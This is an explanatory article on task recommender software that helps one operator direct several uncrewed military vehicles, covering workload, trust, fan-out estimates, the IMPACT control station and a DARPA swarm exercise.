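# Recommender systems for commanding several autonomous vehicles: operator workload, trust and explanation

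## What is a task recommender for several uncrewed vehicles, and why is one wanted?

A task recommender is software that helps one person direct several uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, boats or ground vehicles with no one aboard) by proposing what the vehicles should do next. The person, called the operator, accepts, changes or rejects each proposal and is responsible for the decision. Most work on such software is military, and much of it uses the same scenario, in which an operator at several screens has to keep a mixed group of vehicles usefully busy defending a base's perimeter and important buildings.

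Suppose an alarm sounds at the north fence while an operator has twelve vehicles out, most of them on patrol. The control station shows a proposal to send one small aircraft to inspect the fence, arriving in two minutes by a route that stays clear of the runway. A ground vehicle is closer, but it is watching the ammunition store. The operator can approve the proposal. If fog has come in and she doubts the aircraft's camera will see much, she can send the ground vehicle instead. If she decides this is another false alarm, she can leave every vehicle on its current task.

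### Steering, delegating and judging a proposal

Nobody can directly control the movement of twelve vehicles at once. An operator can instead delegate by naming a task and a place, and software chooses the vehicles, routes and sensor actions. Research stations often package high-level tasks such as "inspect this point" as named "plays", a term from team sports.

*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes how this works in IMPACT, a prototype control station whose development the US Air Force Research Laboratory led. The operator calls for air surveillance of a building. One piece of software then recommends an aircraft based on factors such as travel time and fuel, another plots a route around no-fly zones, and a third monitors progress and alerts the operator if the aircraft will be late.

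That example already includes a recommendation, but only about which vehicle to use. The operator notices on her own that the building needs watching and chooses surveillance as the response. A task recommender takes over part of this earlier step too. It responds to the alarm by proposing the play itself, so the operator judges an order instead of composing one. She has to think about the situation at least a little to compose an order, but she can approve one with a click and hardly think at all. Much of the later research on trust and explanation stems from this difference.

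The boundaries are not strict in practice. IMPACT lets the same person drive a vehicle with keyboard and mouse, call a play and leave the details to the software, or call a play and add conditions that the software may not have information about, such as the fog. Outside the laboratory, delegation has reached fighter cockpits. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reported in October 2026 that an airborne fighter pilot had given high-level directives to an uncrewed aircraft made by Anduril. A recommender would also suggest to the pilot which directive to give.

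### Supervisory control, and where the person sits in it

This kind of work is generally called supervisory control. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a NATO report on the subject, Draper and van Breda (2012) describe an operator who oversees automated events, makes sure the right one starts at the right time, and deals with unexpected changes to the mission plan. They also anticipate vehicles that would make some decisions themselves. The supervisor of such vehicles has to judge quickly whether each decision is sensible and how it affects the wider mission.

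Draper and van Breda name several problems with the supervisor's role. One is vigilance, since people are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. Another is brittle automation, which works well in the conditions its designers planned for and fails abruptly outside them. These problems compound each other, because the supervisor is most likely to have to intervene after a long period with nothing to do.

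Two terms describe how much control the operator keeps. With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for approval before it acts, so the aircraft stays on patrol until the operator clicks "yes". With a human *on the loop*, the system acts without waiting but the operator can step in, so the aircraft turns towards the fence at once and the operator can call it back. The two arrangements differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond, which is quite often the case when the operator is busy.

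A recommender that leaves the choice of task to the operator keeps her in the loop for that choice. Once she accepts a task, the aircraft flies its route without further approval, so she is on the loop during the flight. Because one control station can fit both descriptions, a claim that a person is "in the loop" is hard to assess without knowing which decision it refers to. Slides from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of its defence department, put the label "human on the loop" beside a recommender that sits on top of lower-level autonomy. That label suits the vehicles' movements better than the choice of task.

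### Workload, situation awareness, trust and reliance

*Workload* is the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention and effort. It depends on the person as well as the task, because a task that exhausts a novice may leave an expert with attention to spare. Researchers measure it with rating scales, physiological signals such as heart rate, or performance, often on a second task that people do worse as the main one gets harder.

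Researchers often measure workload with two rating scales. With the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate a task on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and researchers usually combine the six ratings into a score out of 100. The Bedford scale, which comes from British flight testing, gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Raters choose the number by answering a few yes-or-no questions about whether the task was possible, whether the workload was tolerable and how much capacity they had left.

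*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. In the fence example, the operator perceives the alarm. She understands it if she knows that the wind has been setting off that sensor all morning, and she projects what comes next if she sees that sending the aircraft will leave the harbour without cover for ten minutes. Automation can lower workload but also damage situation awareness, because some of the tasks it removes helped the operator keep track of what was happening.

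*Trust* is the operator's expectation that the software will serve her purposes when she cannot check everything. *Reliance* is what she does with its recommendations. The two often go together, but not always, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure how often people followed bad advice. An operator with little trust in the software may accept its proposals anyway because three alarms are sounding and she has no time to plan. Another may trust it highly but still check each proposal because her orders require it.

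Human-autonomy teaming is the design approach that treats people and autonomous software as partners who divide and coordinate work. *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a NASA presentation to a NATO working group, aims for people to trust automation more when that is appropriate and less when it is not. It proposes making the reasoning behind automated recommendations transparent, so that people can direct their supervision to the functions that need it.

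Public discussion usually stresses only increasing trust. Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, reported that Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, thinks simulations and exercises will be key to boosting trust between operators and their uncrewed aircraft. Exercises could well do that, but good ones will also show operators where the aircraft fail, and operators should then trust them less in those situations.

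### How the idea developed

Frost and colleagues trace IMPACT's method of calling plays for uncrewed vehicles to a 2004 conference paper by Miller and others. That paper set out a "playbook" for controlling several uncrewed aircraft of different types.

In 2007, a NATO task group published a broad review of human factors in uncrewed military vehicles. A successor group, HFM-170, concentrated on one operator supervising several vehicles. According to Draper and van Breda, it was instructed to demonstrate technology more and discuss research papers less. Its members met about every six months over three years and settled on 15 demonstrations in eight countries, many of them live tests with real vehicles. Sweden looked at how an operator running several ground vehicles switches between tasks, and Portugal looked at how to distribute workload among several operators. RoboLeader, one of the four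 American demonstrations, used software agents in a supervisory role over multiple vehicles, an approach similar to that of later recommenders.

Several projects were making uncrewed vehicles more autonomous, but Draper and van Breda wrote of a "dearth of information" about how best to couple intelligent autonomy with human decision-making.

In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) describe IMPACT, a station that combines vehicle allocation, route planning, recommended courses of action (complete candidate plans for reaching an objective) and an interface built around plays. They say that in evaluations, one operator effectively managed a dozen simulated vehicles in base defence. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand later extended the station as Allied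 IMPACT.

An operator using plays still has to remember which events need a response, which responses are under way and which have finished. Frost and colleagues describe a separate display, the Task Manager, designed to help with this. Twenty-four people tried it, half with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. They rated its overall look and feel at 4.38 out of 5 on average, but they wanted to see the state of each task at a glance instead of opening another window. This is a small finding about one display, but it shows that the operator's effort goes into keeping track of tasks once nobody is steering the vehicles.

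The Australian group wanted to reduce this remaining effort. In their 2016 "on the loop" slides, *Machine-Learning & Recommender Systems for C2 of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gossink, Moy and colleagues aimed to reduce "the cognitive burden on operators" through recommendations, alerts and constraints. ("C2" is command and control.) A recommendation proposes an action, such as sending the aircraft to the fence. An alert draws the operator's attention to something she might miss, such as the aircraft being low on fuel. A constraint hides options, such as a vehicle that cannot get there, so that she never has to consider them.

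The group had only limited access to IMPACT, so it planned a recommender that would attach loosely to any underlying control system and learn what to suggest, even in situations that nobody had written rules for. The slides describe an aim and some early prototypes but include no measurements of operators' workload. Whether recommendations reduce that workload was still an open question when the group wrote the slides.

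### The warning of December 2026

For most of this history the operator was a volunteer at a simulator. That is changing, most clearly with the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed aircraft that are to fly with crewed fighters. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the service has ordered two designs into production, expects them to enter service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 by 2032. F-22 fighter pilots are due to be the first to control them from the air. Unlike an operator at a base-defence station, they will also have to fly their own aircraft at the same time.

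On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference panel that operators already face a "massive cognitive load" that keeps them from doing everything the service needs in real time. He said of the uncrewed aircraft that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He wanted a system like a telephone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. It would draw on every available sensor, make some sense of the data and pass the result to the person who decides where to point and what to shoot. He said the system would not be good enough until that decision was largely intuitive in battle.

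Trevithick reports no measurements to support these remarks, and where they concern CCAs they are a forecast, because no unit operates the aircraft yet. Still, Cropsey's office oversees the Air Force's research, development and testing, and Trevithick notes that senior officials have raised similar points before and that the Navy and the Marine Corps face the same questions. The number of aircraft per pilot is also unsettled. Proposals range from three to eight per crewed fighter, and Trevithick finds it unclear what the Air Force currently expects.

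A recommender is an obvious candidate for the job that Cropsey describes, because it replaces a mass of sensor data with a few proposals. It also creates a problem that the telephone comparison overlooks. A pilot who sees a simple proposal without the data behind it may be unable to tell that it is wrong, whereas a telephone's owner finds out at once if a call has failed.

### Fewer people, less work, better decisions

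Advocates of recommenders tend to make three claims without separating them: that fewer operators can handle the same number of vehicles, that each operator will have less workload, and that decisions will improve. In one talk, Cropsey went from cognitive load to "faster, better, more lethal decisions". The claims need different evidence, and achieving one benefit can prevent another.

The number of vehicles per operator can leave out other people who are needed. In experiments with IMPACT, the operator managed the movement and tasking of the vehicles, while a sensor operator elsewhere, simulated or played by the experimenters, was responsible for watching the video and reporting what it showed. The ratio of one operator to twelve vehicles therefore described only the control station, and does not mean that one person could do all the work that twelve vehicles create.

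Whether a recommender reduces an operator's workload depends on what the organisation does with any effort it saves. Suppose each vehicle needs ten minutes of the operator's attention in an hour, and a recommender cuts this to six. With five vehicles, her busy time falls from 50 minutes to 30. If her commander then gives her five more vehicles, it rises to 60, leaving her no time for anything unexpected. The recommender has worked as promised and the base needs half as many operators, but she is worse off than before she had it. The worry grows with the number of vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) starts from the general concern that such a swarm might tax a person's workload "to the breaking point".

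A recommender can reduce an operator's workload and let her cover more vehicles without improving her decisions. If she accepts every proposal, she has very little work, but her decisions are exactly as good as the software's. If she examines each proposal, she may choose better than she or the software would alone, though she will probably be slower and more tired. To measure whether decisions improve, a researcher has to know the best available option in each case and count how often the operator chooses it with and without the recommender. The designer of a simulated base can set up cases where the best option is known. This is much harder in a live exercise, because nobody sees what the vehicle that stayed behind would have found at the fence.

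## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

*Fan-out* is an estimate of how many vehicles one operator can keep working effectively. It depends on two lengths of time. *Neglect time* is how long a vehicle can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to restore its performance, including working out what is wrong and giving the order.

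Suppose a patrol aircraft works well for 120 seconds after each order and then needs 20 seconds of attention. One cycle lasts 140 seconds, and the aircraft takes up a seventh of the operator's time. She can therefore serve seven such aircraft in turn, and when she finishes with the seventh, the first needs her again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out this way, as the inverse of the share of attention that one robot demands:

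fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The 1 in the formula stands for the vehicle the operator is currently dealing with, and it belongs there only if that vehicle keeps working during the interaction. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore count only the part of the interaction during which the robot is also active. The whole interaction counts for a car, which moves while its driver steers, but none of it counts for a factory robot that stands still while someone sets it up. If each patrol aircraft also stopped working while the operator dealt with it, the estimate would be six.

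Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the machine. Olsen and Wood first measured it by placing robots at random and timing how long they ran unattended. These times were much longer than those in actual use, because people redirected robots before they got stuck and gave short tasks to robots they didn't trust. A designer can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the vehicle down, but the vehicle then takes longer to reach its destination.

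Even if both times are right, seven aircraft would keep the operator busy every second. Several studies have found that performance gets significantly worse once people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time, a level this operator would reach with just under five aircraft.

### Time spent waiting

The formula assumes that a vehicle gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. It also waits while she works on its own problem, but they count that as interaction time. Their version is:

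fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The table applies it to the patrol aircraft, with all times in seconds.

| Case | Neglect | Interaction | Waiting | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 120 | 20 | 0 | 7 |
| Vehicles wait for attention | 120 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| A recommender halves interaction time | 120 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| The operator also reads an explanation | 120 | 15 | 20 | 4.4 |

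The last two rows keep the wait at 20 seconds, which is reasonable only if vehicles wait because the operator fails to notice they are idle. If they wait in a queue instead, the wait depends on interaction time. Suppose vehicles always need attention in groups of three. The first is served at once, the second waits 20 seconds and the third waits 40, so the average wait is 20 seconds. A recommender that halves interaction time also halves these waits, which raises the estimate from 4 back to 7.

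Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control, not as a prediction. The limit is rough, partly because the formula in effect counts the same seconds twice when the operator works on one vehicle while another waits. Waiting time also grows with the number of vehicles, so a wait measured with four vehicles cannot simply be applied to seven.

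### What a recommender can speed up

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking the robots and choosing which one to deal with, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. A recommender can shorten the first part by picking out the event that matters, and the third by proposing a response. It can also reduce the command to a click, but in their experience commands take up little of the interaction time when there are several robots. It has little effect on neglect time, which depends mostly on what the vehicle can do unaided.

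The recommender also gives the operator the new job of judging its proposals. In the table, reading an explanation takes five of the ten seconds that the recommender saved. That may still be worthwhile if it helps the operator catch mistakes. Suppose one proposal in ten is wrong and each mistake takes 60 seconds to correct. Reading ten explanations takes 50 seconds, so it saves time only if it helps the operator catch more than five in six of the mistakes. If a mistake destroys a vehicle or kills someone, catching a much smaller share would justify the reading.

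A recommender can also add work in a less obvious way. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft that had to strike targets at set times. They were split into four groups of three, and each group used a different display. One display was a table of text and another was a graphical timeline. A third added recommendations to the timeline, such as moving a strike to avoid a busy period that the software predicted. With the fourth, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

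The people who received recommendations struggled most in the busier of two sessions. They fixated on improving the future schedule and left aircraft that needed immediate attention waiting. Accepting a recommendation sometimes made things worse because it removed one conflict but created another later. By the revised formula, these operators could not manage even the four aircraft they had.

Counting waiting time reduced the estimated capacity in the busier session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest for the software that fired by itself, so automating the action did not eliminate waiting. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. With three people per display, the experiment is too small to show how often recommendations distract operators, but it does show one way they can.

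### Dependent vehicles, bursts and switching

Fan-out treats the vehicles as independent. If two robots are pushing one heavy box, each robot's progress depends on what the other does. The operator can't leave one alone while she deals with the other, so a separate neglect time for each robot means little.

Dependence can also limit a mission when the operator has time to spare. *Planning and Monitoring Multi-Job Type Swarm Search and Service Missions*, by Chandarana, Hughes and colleagues, considers a swarm that searches an area while some of its vehicles break off to deal with what they find. Each job needs a certain number of vehicles, and the swarm drops the job if too few are available. For example, if each gas leak needs four vehicles, a swarm of ten can deal with only two leaks at once. It drops a third leak even if the operator is idle.

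Demand in such a mission also varies, because the swarm covers less ground and finds fewer jobs when vehicles leave, then finds more when they return. Chandarana and colleagues built a model to predict how many jobs a swarm of a given size would drop. In an earlier study with 20 people, those who saw a simpler model's predictions planned cheaper missions with smaller swarms. Recommending how many vehicles to send may therefore be as useful as recommending where to send them.

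Bursts of events cause delays even when vehicles are independent. If a radio fault stops all seven patrol aircraft at once and the operator needs 20 seconds for each, the last one waits two minutes. An average over a quiet hour would not show this delay, which matters because base defence consists largely of quiet hours interrupted by emergencies.

Switching between vehicles also takes time. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse movements when an operator had selected an aircraft, but not when the operator had understood its situation, so they could not measure switching time separately. If switching adds five seconds to each 20-second interaction, the original estimate of seven vehicles falls to 5.8. An operator with more vehicles also has more varied situations to keep in mind, so interaction time should rise with the number of vehicles, although the formula treats it as fixed.

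Finally, the operator has to choose the right vehicle to attend to. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) asked 16 people to use two, four, six or eight robots to collect objects from a simulated building. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside after eight minutes. Scores were best with four to six robots. With eight, people collected no more objects and left more robots inside.

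The operators could have left two of the eight robots outside, but only three people did. Most sent in too many and spent the last minute trying to get them out. Crandall and colleagues then used a simulation to work out which robot an operator should attend to next. They concluded that operators should treat such calculations as guidance, not orders, because small changes in the situation could make the model wrong. This is a reason for a system to recommend a robot but let the operator choose a different one.

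### One supervisor and a hundred robots

Adams and colleagues conclude that one human can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of mixed types. Their evidence comes from a field exercise that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran in November 2021 at an urban training site at Fort Campbell. Two swarm commanders took turns using a virtual-reality headset to direct small aircraft and ground vehicles as they searched buildings and dealt with mock threats. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had been on the project since 2017.

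The swarm mixed real and simulated vehicles, in proportions that changed from shift to shift. On the day official visitors came, the team set out 91 real vehicles, and the commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. After most of the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. Fewer than 103 worked at any one time, because aircraft batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the mock threats disabled many vehicles. Both commanders ran the largest swarm together, which had 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles.

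These numbers are possible because the commander mostly gave orders to groups. The team prepared a mission plan in advance, and on the visitors' day it launched eight tasks, each for several vehicles. For many other orders, software could choose the vehicles. Fan-out for a swarm is better counted in tasks than in vehicles, because an operator who can handle only four tasks can direct a hundred vehicles if each task occupies 25 of them.

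The researchers asked the commanders to rate their workload about every ten minutes and also estimated it every five seconds from sensor data. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while other equipment recorded speech and background noise. Neural networks developed for a different supervisory job used these signals to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking load. The headset had no eye tracker and left no room for one, so the researchers used an average value for visual load from a model of that other job. They also had to replace many noise readings and some of the speech data after equipment failed.

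The combined estimate ran from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 reached that level, which is 3.1 per cent (the paper gives 3.2). The share was higher while the visitors watched, at 16 per cent. The longest unbroken overload occurred the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the commander was trying to issue orders through a failing system.

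Choosing vehicles by hand also caused strain. Software had made the large swarm manageable, but one commander's workload rose sharply when he could not trust the automatic choice of vehicles and had to specify them himself, order after order. He felt "red lined". On one shift, he had to launch only simulated aircraft from a staging area that also held real ones, and he knew a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

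Two trained supervisors did the job, which shows that it is possible but not how many other people could do it, how much training they would need or how performance changes as a swarm grows. The thousands of estimates don't help much with these questions because they come from the same two people. Both were also unusually well prepared, and one repaired a display fault mid-shift. No shift repeated the same mission with, say, 20 vehicles for comparison.

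Another reason for caution about the 3 per cent figure is that the estimate used a constant for visual load, even though supervising a swarm is largely visual work. The estimate therefore could not reflect moments when the operator had too much to look at.

### Comparing announced numbers

Announcements often give the number of vehicles and little else. One operator ran 17 vehicles in an Allied IMPACT trial, and the Fort Campbell commanders deployed more than a hundred, but these counts alone don't show how much better one system is than the other. An operator who approves a patrol route once an hour can supervise far more vehicles than one who must identify a target every few minutes. The number also depends on what the software does without the operator, and on whether one order moves one vehicle or 25.

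The number of vehicles one person can control should also be reported with an error rate. In the experiment by Crandall and colleagues, one person could control eight robots, but most people would have scored better with six. False alarms also matter, and Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the usual fan-out model leaves them out. At Fort Campbell, the vehicles looked for printed tags that stood for people, bombs and other objects. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise the real things might make more mistakes and give the commander more work.

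Proposals to give each fighter pilot three to eight uncrewed aircraft also lack this information. If each uncrewed aircraft takes a seventh of the operator's attention, as in the first example, a pilot who needs two-thirds of her attention to fly her own aircraft could supervise only two, even with no waiting.

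## How does a planner turn an event into a proposed task?

A planner can propose a response to an event only if its developers have linked that kind of event to a response. IMPACT stores these responses as plays. The programs that plan and monitor plays share a framework that Draper and colleagues describe as extensible, so developers can add a program without rebuilding the station.

The alarm at the north fence shows how these programs fit together.

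### From a message to a task

In experiments with IMPACT, events usually reach the operator as chat messages from a commander or from the sensor operator who watches the video. *Machine Learning Approach for Task Generation in Uncertain Environments* (Marsh, Dzieciuch and Lange, 2017) divides such messages into four parts: a time, a place, a duration and the vehicle or sensor needed. One example in the paper is a request for pictures of the ammunition store for 40 minutes. A message reporting movement at the north fence gives a place and implies "now", but does not specify the duration or the vehicle. Marsh and colleagues say that extracting these parts from ordinary language needed further development.

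The Task Manager turns the message into an entry on a list. An early prototype searched the chat for wording that its developers had linked to a type of task, and created the task when it found a match. This covered only some tasks, so the operator had to create the rest herself. Marsh and colleagues note that creating tasks by hand can become onerous when she is already overloaded.

In Frost and colleagues' version, the fence task appears as an icon in a row that shows its priority, with the most urgent row at the top. Clicking the icon opens the original message, the time since the task was created, and a list of subtasks with who has each one and whether it is finished. No vehicle has moved yet, and the entry records that the fence needs checking but doesn't specify how.

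### From a task to a play

The idea of calling plays is older than IMPACT. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes an interface for one or a few people directing teams of vehicles, perhaps while flying an aircraft themselves. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step.

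An early version of IMPACT offered 13 plays for six vehicles. The operator chose a play from a panel of icons called the Play Creator, in which a plus sign meant watching a point, a line meant a road and a square meant an area. For the fence, the operator might choose air surveillance of a point. For some events, such as mortar fire or someone running a gate, developers had prepared responses that the operator could call up and then monitor. These prepared responses were the closest the software came to proposing a task by itself.

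To call a play she needs to give only its type and a place. She can also specify much more, as the table shows.

| Detail | What the operator can set | What the software does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A named point, an item from a list or a click on the map | Cannot plan without a place |
| Time | The start and duration given in the order | Estimates when a vehicle can arrive |
| Weather | Conditions such as fog | Uses the conditions it has on record |
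| Vehicle | A particular vehicle or type of sensor | Recommends a vehicle |
| Priority | What to optimise, such as speed or fuel | Applies its built-in priorities |
| Route | Manual control of the vehicle's movement | Plots a route around no-fly zones |

For example, if the operator knows about fog but doesn't update the weather setting, the software still produces a plan, and that plan looks as complete as one based on the right weather.

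The operator can enter all this by mouse, touch or speech, although speech and touch were hard to use in the early version. Six people finished a 20-minute mission with it, calling about five plays each, and they mostly used the mouse. The speech system got about 22 per cent of words wrong even when people used phrases it was designed to recognise. Only one person tried to call plays by touch, and that person completed none correctly.

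### From a play to a vehicle and a route

An *intelligent agent*, here a program that reasons about vehicles and tasks, works out which vehicle should go. It has to discard vehicles that cannot do the job before it compares the rest. Even a fast aircraft is unsuitable if it lacks the fuel to reach the fence and return, or if its camera cannot see through the fog.

The operator's choice of play has already ruled out some vehicles. When she asks for *air* surveillance, the planner excludes the ground vehicle near the fence, even if it would have been the best choice. If she checks only the recommended aircraft, she may not notice that she called the wrong play.

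The agent then compares the remaining vehicles on factors such as travel time, fuel use and environmental conditions. A separate program, the cooperative control algorithm, finds the quickest permitted route. An aircraft that is close to the fence in a straight line may have to fly a long way round the runway, so a planner needs at least a rough route for each candidate before it can rank them properly.

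A planner can present a single recommendation or a short list. Twelve people at a US Air Force base tried both in a simplified task, in which they had 30 seconds to choose one of eight vehicles. The vehicles differed in the points they would earn, the time and fuel they would need, and their chance of being detected. The software always displayed its top recommendation as text, while a graph showed one, four or all eight options. People could see the figures for any vehicle by moving the mouse over it.

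People chose fastest with four options and slowest with one, because with one they kept calling up the figures for the alternatives. They also rated their workload highest with one. Seven of the 12 preferred four options, four preferred eight, and the last person's preference depended on which of two versions of the software made the recommendations. An operator with more confidence in the software might accept the single option without checking the alternatives, which would be faster but would leave any mistake in place.

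### Approval and changes of plan

IMPACT draws the proposed route on the map as a dashed line. The operator approves the play by clicking a check mark or saying "Confirm", and the line becomes solid. The *autonomics framework*, the program that monitors plays, then compares the aircraft's progress with the plan and alerts the operator if the aircraft will arrive late.

The operator can edit a play while it is running. During training, people changed an aircraft's circling pattern to a figure of eight without calling the play again. After a larger change, the planner has to compare all the vehicles again from their current positions, and the operator has to judge a new proposal. For example, if the aircraft's battery runs low after ten minutes at the fence, the aircraft originally ranked second may now be on the other side of the base, and the ground vehicle may have finished at the ammunition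 store.

One task can also involve several plays, such as sending an aircraft to look at the fence and a ground vehicle to block the road beside it. Users of the Task Manager told Frost and colleagues that they wanted a clearer connection between tasks and plays. The redesigned version gives each task a colour and uses the same colour for every play called in response. A bar under each icon, with one section for each subtask, fills in as the work is done. When Frost and colleagues described the redesign in 2022, they had not yet tested whether it helped.

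### How priorities change the recommendation

The simplest way to compare vehicles is to score each one on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight that represents the criterion's importance, and add up the results. The following example is invented to show the method and is not IMPACT's own algorithm. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher being better, and the weights add up to 1:

total = speed weight × speed + fuel weight × fuel + concealment weight × concealment

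Vehicle 1 is fast but uses a lot of fuel and is fairly easy to see. Vehicle 2 is slower, uses less fuel and is harder to see.

| | Speed | Fuel | Concealment | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Vehicle 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

With the first set of weights, the planner recommends vehicle 2. With the second set, which gives speed more importance, it recommends vehicle 1. The vehicles, the weather and the fence are the same in both cases. An operator who disagrees with the recommendation may therefore accept the planner's facts but consider speed more important than its weights reflect.

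Vehicle 1 leads by 0.3 on speed and trails by 0.4 on both fuel and concealment, so its overall lead is 0.3 times the speed weight minus 0.4 times the combined weight of the other two. The vehicles tie when the speed weight is 4/7, or about 0.57. Above that, vehicle 1 wins however the remaining weight is divided. An operator who knew this would only have to decide whether speed deserves more than about 0.57 of the total weight, which is easier than choosing three weights.

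The designer also makes a hidden judgement when converting minutes and litres into scores. Suppose an immediate arrival gets a speed score of 1 and an arrival after 20 minutes gets 0. Vehicle 1's score of 0.9 then means it arrives in two minutes, and vehicle 2's score of 0.6 means it arrives in eight. If the designer had stretched the scale to 40 minutes, the same arrival times would score 0.95 and 0.8. With the weights that favour speed, the totals would become 0.795 for vehicle 1 and 0.81 for vehicle 2, so the recommendation would change again. An operator could see the weights, agree with them and still not know why the planner recommended the slower vehicle.

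Adding up scores can also let high scores on some criteria outweigh a failure that should rule a vehicle out. A third vehicle might score 1 on speed and 0.9 on concealment but 0 on fuel, because it does not have enough to get home. With the weights that favour speed, its total is 0.79, which is higher than either of the others. A planner therefore needs to remove unsuitable vehicles before it compares scores.

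The 12 people who chose among eight vehicles knew which criteria the software considered but not how much each one counted. Several complained that it gave too much weight to fuel, and many wanted to see the weights and limits behind its recommendations. Their choices matched its recommendation only about 35 per cent of the time. Some of those matches may have been coincidence, so the figure is a poor measure of how often they followed the advice.

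Some experimental planners let the operator change the weights during a mission. This helps the planner adapt to changing conditions, but it also gives her another setting to manage. If she raises the speed weight during an attack and forgets to lower it afterwards, the vehicles will keep burning extra fuel to reach routine patrol points quickly.

### Working agreements

A task needs someone to manage it as well as a suitable vehicle. In the Task Manager's underlying model, each task has one or more *methods*, or ways of doing it, and each method is a set of smaller tasks, which can have methods of their own. Checking the fence might mean sending an aircraft or asking a guard to look. If the method is to send an aircraft, someone has to call the play, follow its progress and assess the result. A person or a program can do each of these jobs, depending on who is able and available.

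A *working agreement* sets out in advance who takes which tasks and under what conditions. For example, an operator might let the software renew routine patrols and handle low-fuel warnings but keep every task near the ammunition store for herself. The Task Manager assigns new tasks by these rules. If it detects that the operator is overloaded, it can also pass a task to a program that can do it, as Marsh and colleagues describe.

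The agreement lets the operator add knowledge that the software lacks, and it should make the software's behaviour easier to predict. IMPACT's developers expected this predictability to increase trust, but they had not yet tested the design. They also let the operator override the agreement and take full control of a task. They warned that this override could lower trust, because people who can always take over may rely on the software too little.

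An agreement saves effort only if its conditions are easy to apply. "The software handles patrols", for example, leaves unclear who should respond when a patrol aircraft detects someone climbing the fence. If neither the operator nor the software has taken responsibility, each may leave it to the other. An early Task Manager display showed one queue of tasks for the operator and another for the software, partly to prevent such confusion. Later users still wanted to see the division of work more quickly. The redesign gives the operator a column for her own tasks and another for shared ones, and she can open further columns for her teammates' tasks.

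### Delegating every task or dividing the roles

A working agreement can have the operator assign all the work, or it can let the software start tasks itself. Frost and colleagues compared these two structures in the same experiment in which they collected their ratings of the Task Manager. Each of the 24 participants had either a human or an autonomous teammate and completed two 30-minute missions in each structure, one simpler and one more complex.

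In the *operator-driven* structure, the participant supervised the teammate and delegated tasks. In the *role-driven* structure, each had a role and started the tasks that belonged to it. Both had their own vehicles, and the Task Manager showed how the work was divided.

Teams performed better on every measure in the role-driven structure, and participants had a lower workload. A likely reason is that an operator who delegates has to notice each task, decide who should do it and pass it on before anyone starts. If that takes 15 seconds and she delegates 20 tasks in half an hour, she spends five minutes on handovers.

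The experiment found no difference in team performance between human and autonomous teammates, but with 12 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest one. Participants paired with another person communicated more and rated their teammate higher for trust and reliability.

The role-driven structure saves time partly by removing the operator's decision about whether a task should happen at all. This does little harm if the teammate chooses sensible tasks, but could do a great deal if it sends the only available aircraft to a false alarm. The better results are therefore not enough to conclude that software should start more tasks by itself. A recommender falls between the two structures, because it proposes a task but doesn't start it. The experiment did not include this arrangement, so its results don't show how much of the benefit would remain if the operator had to approve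 each task.

### Events that the plays do not cover

Marsh and colleagues point out that the Task Manager can help only when it has a representation that connects what is happening to a task. Its library has a finite number of plays, so it cannot cover the unlimited range of events that could occur around a base. Suppose a fishing boat with a dead engine drifts towards the harbour. If the library has a play for inspecting a suspicious boat but none for a rescue, the planner may score every vehicle and recommend the best one for the inspection, but the scores would not show that the crew needs a tow.

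A criterion that the designers left out effectively has a weight of zero, and changing the other weights will not add it to the planner's calculation. For example, a planner with no measure of noise will recommend a loud aircraft that is quick and economical, even if its noise would give away a patrol hiding nearby.

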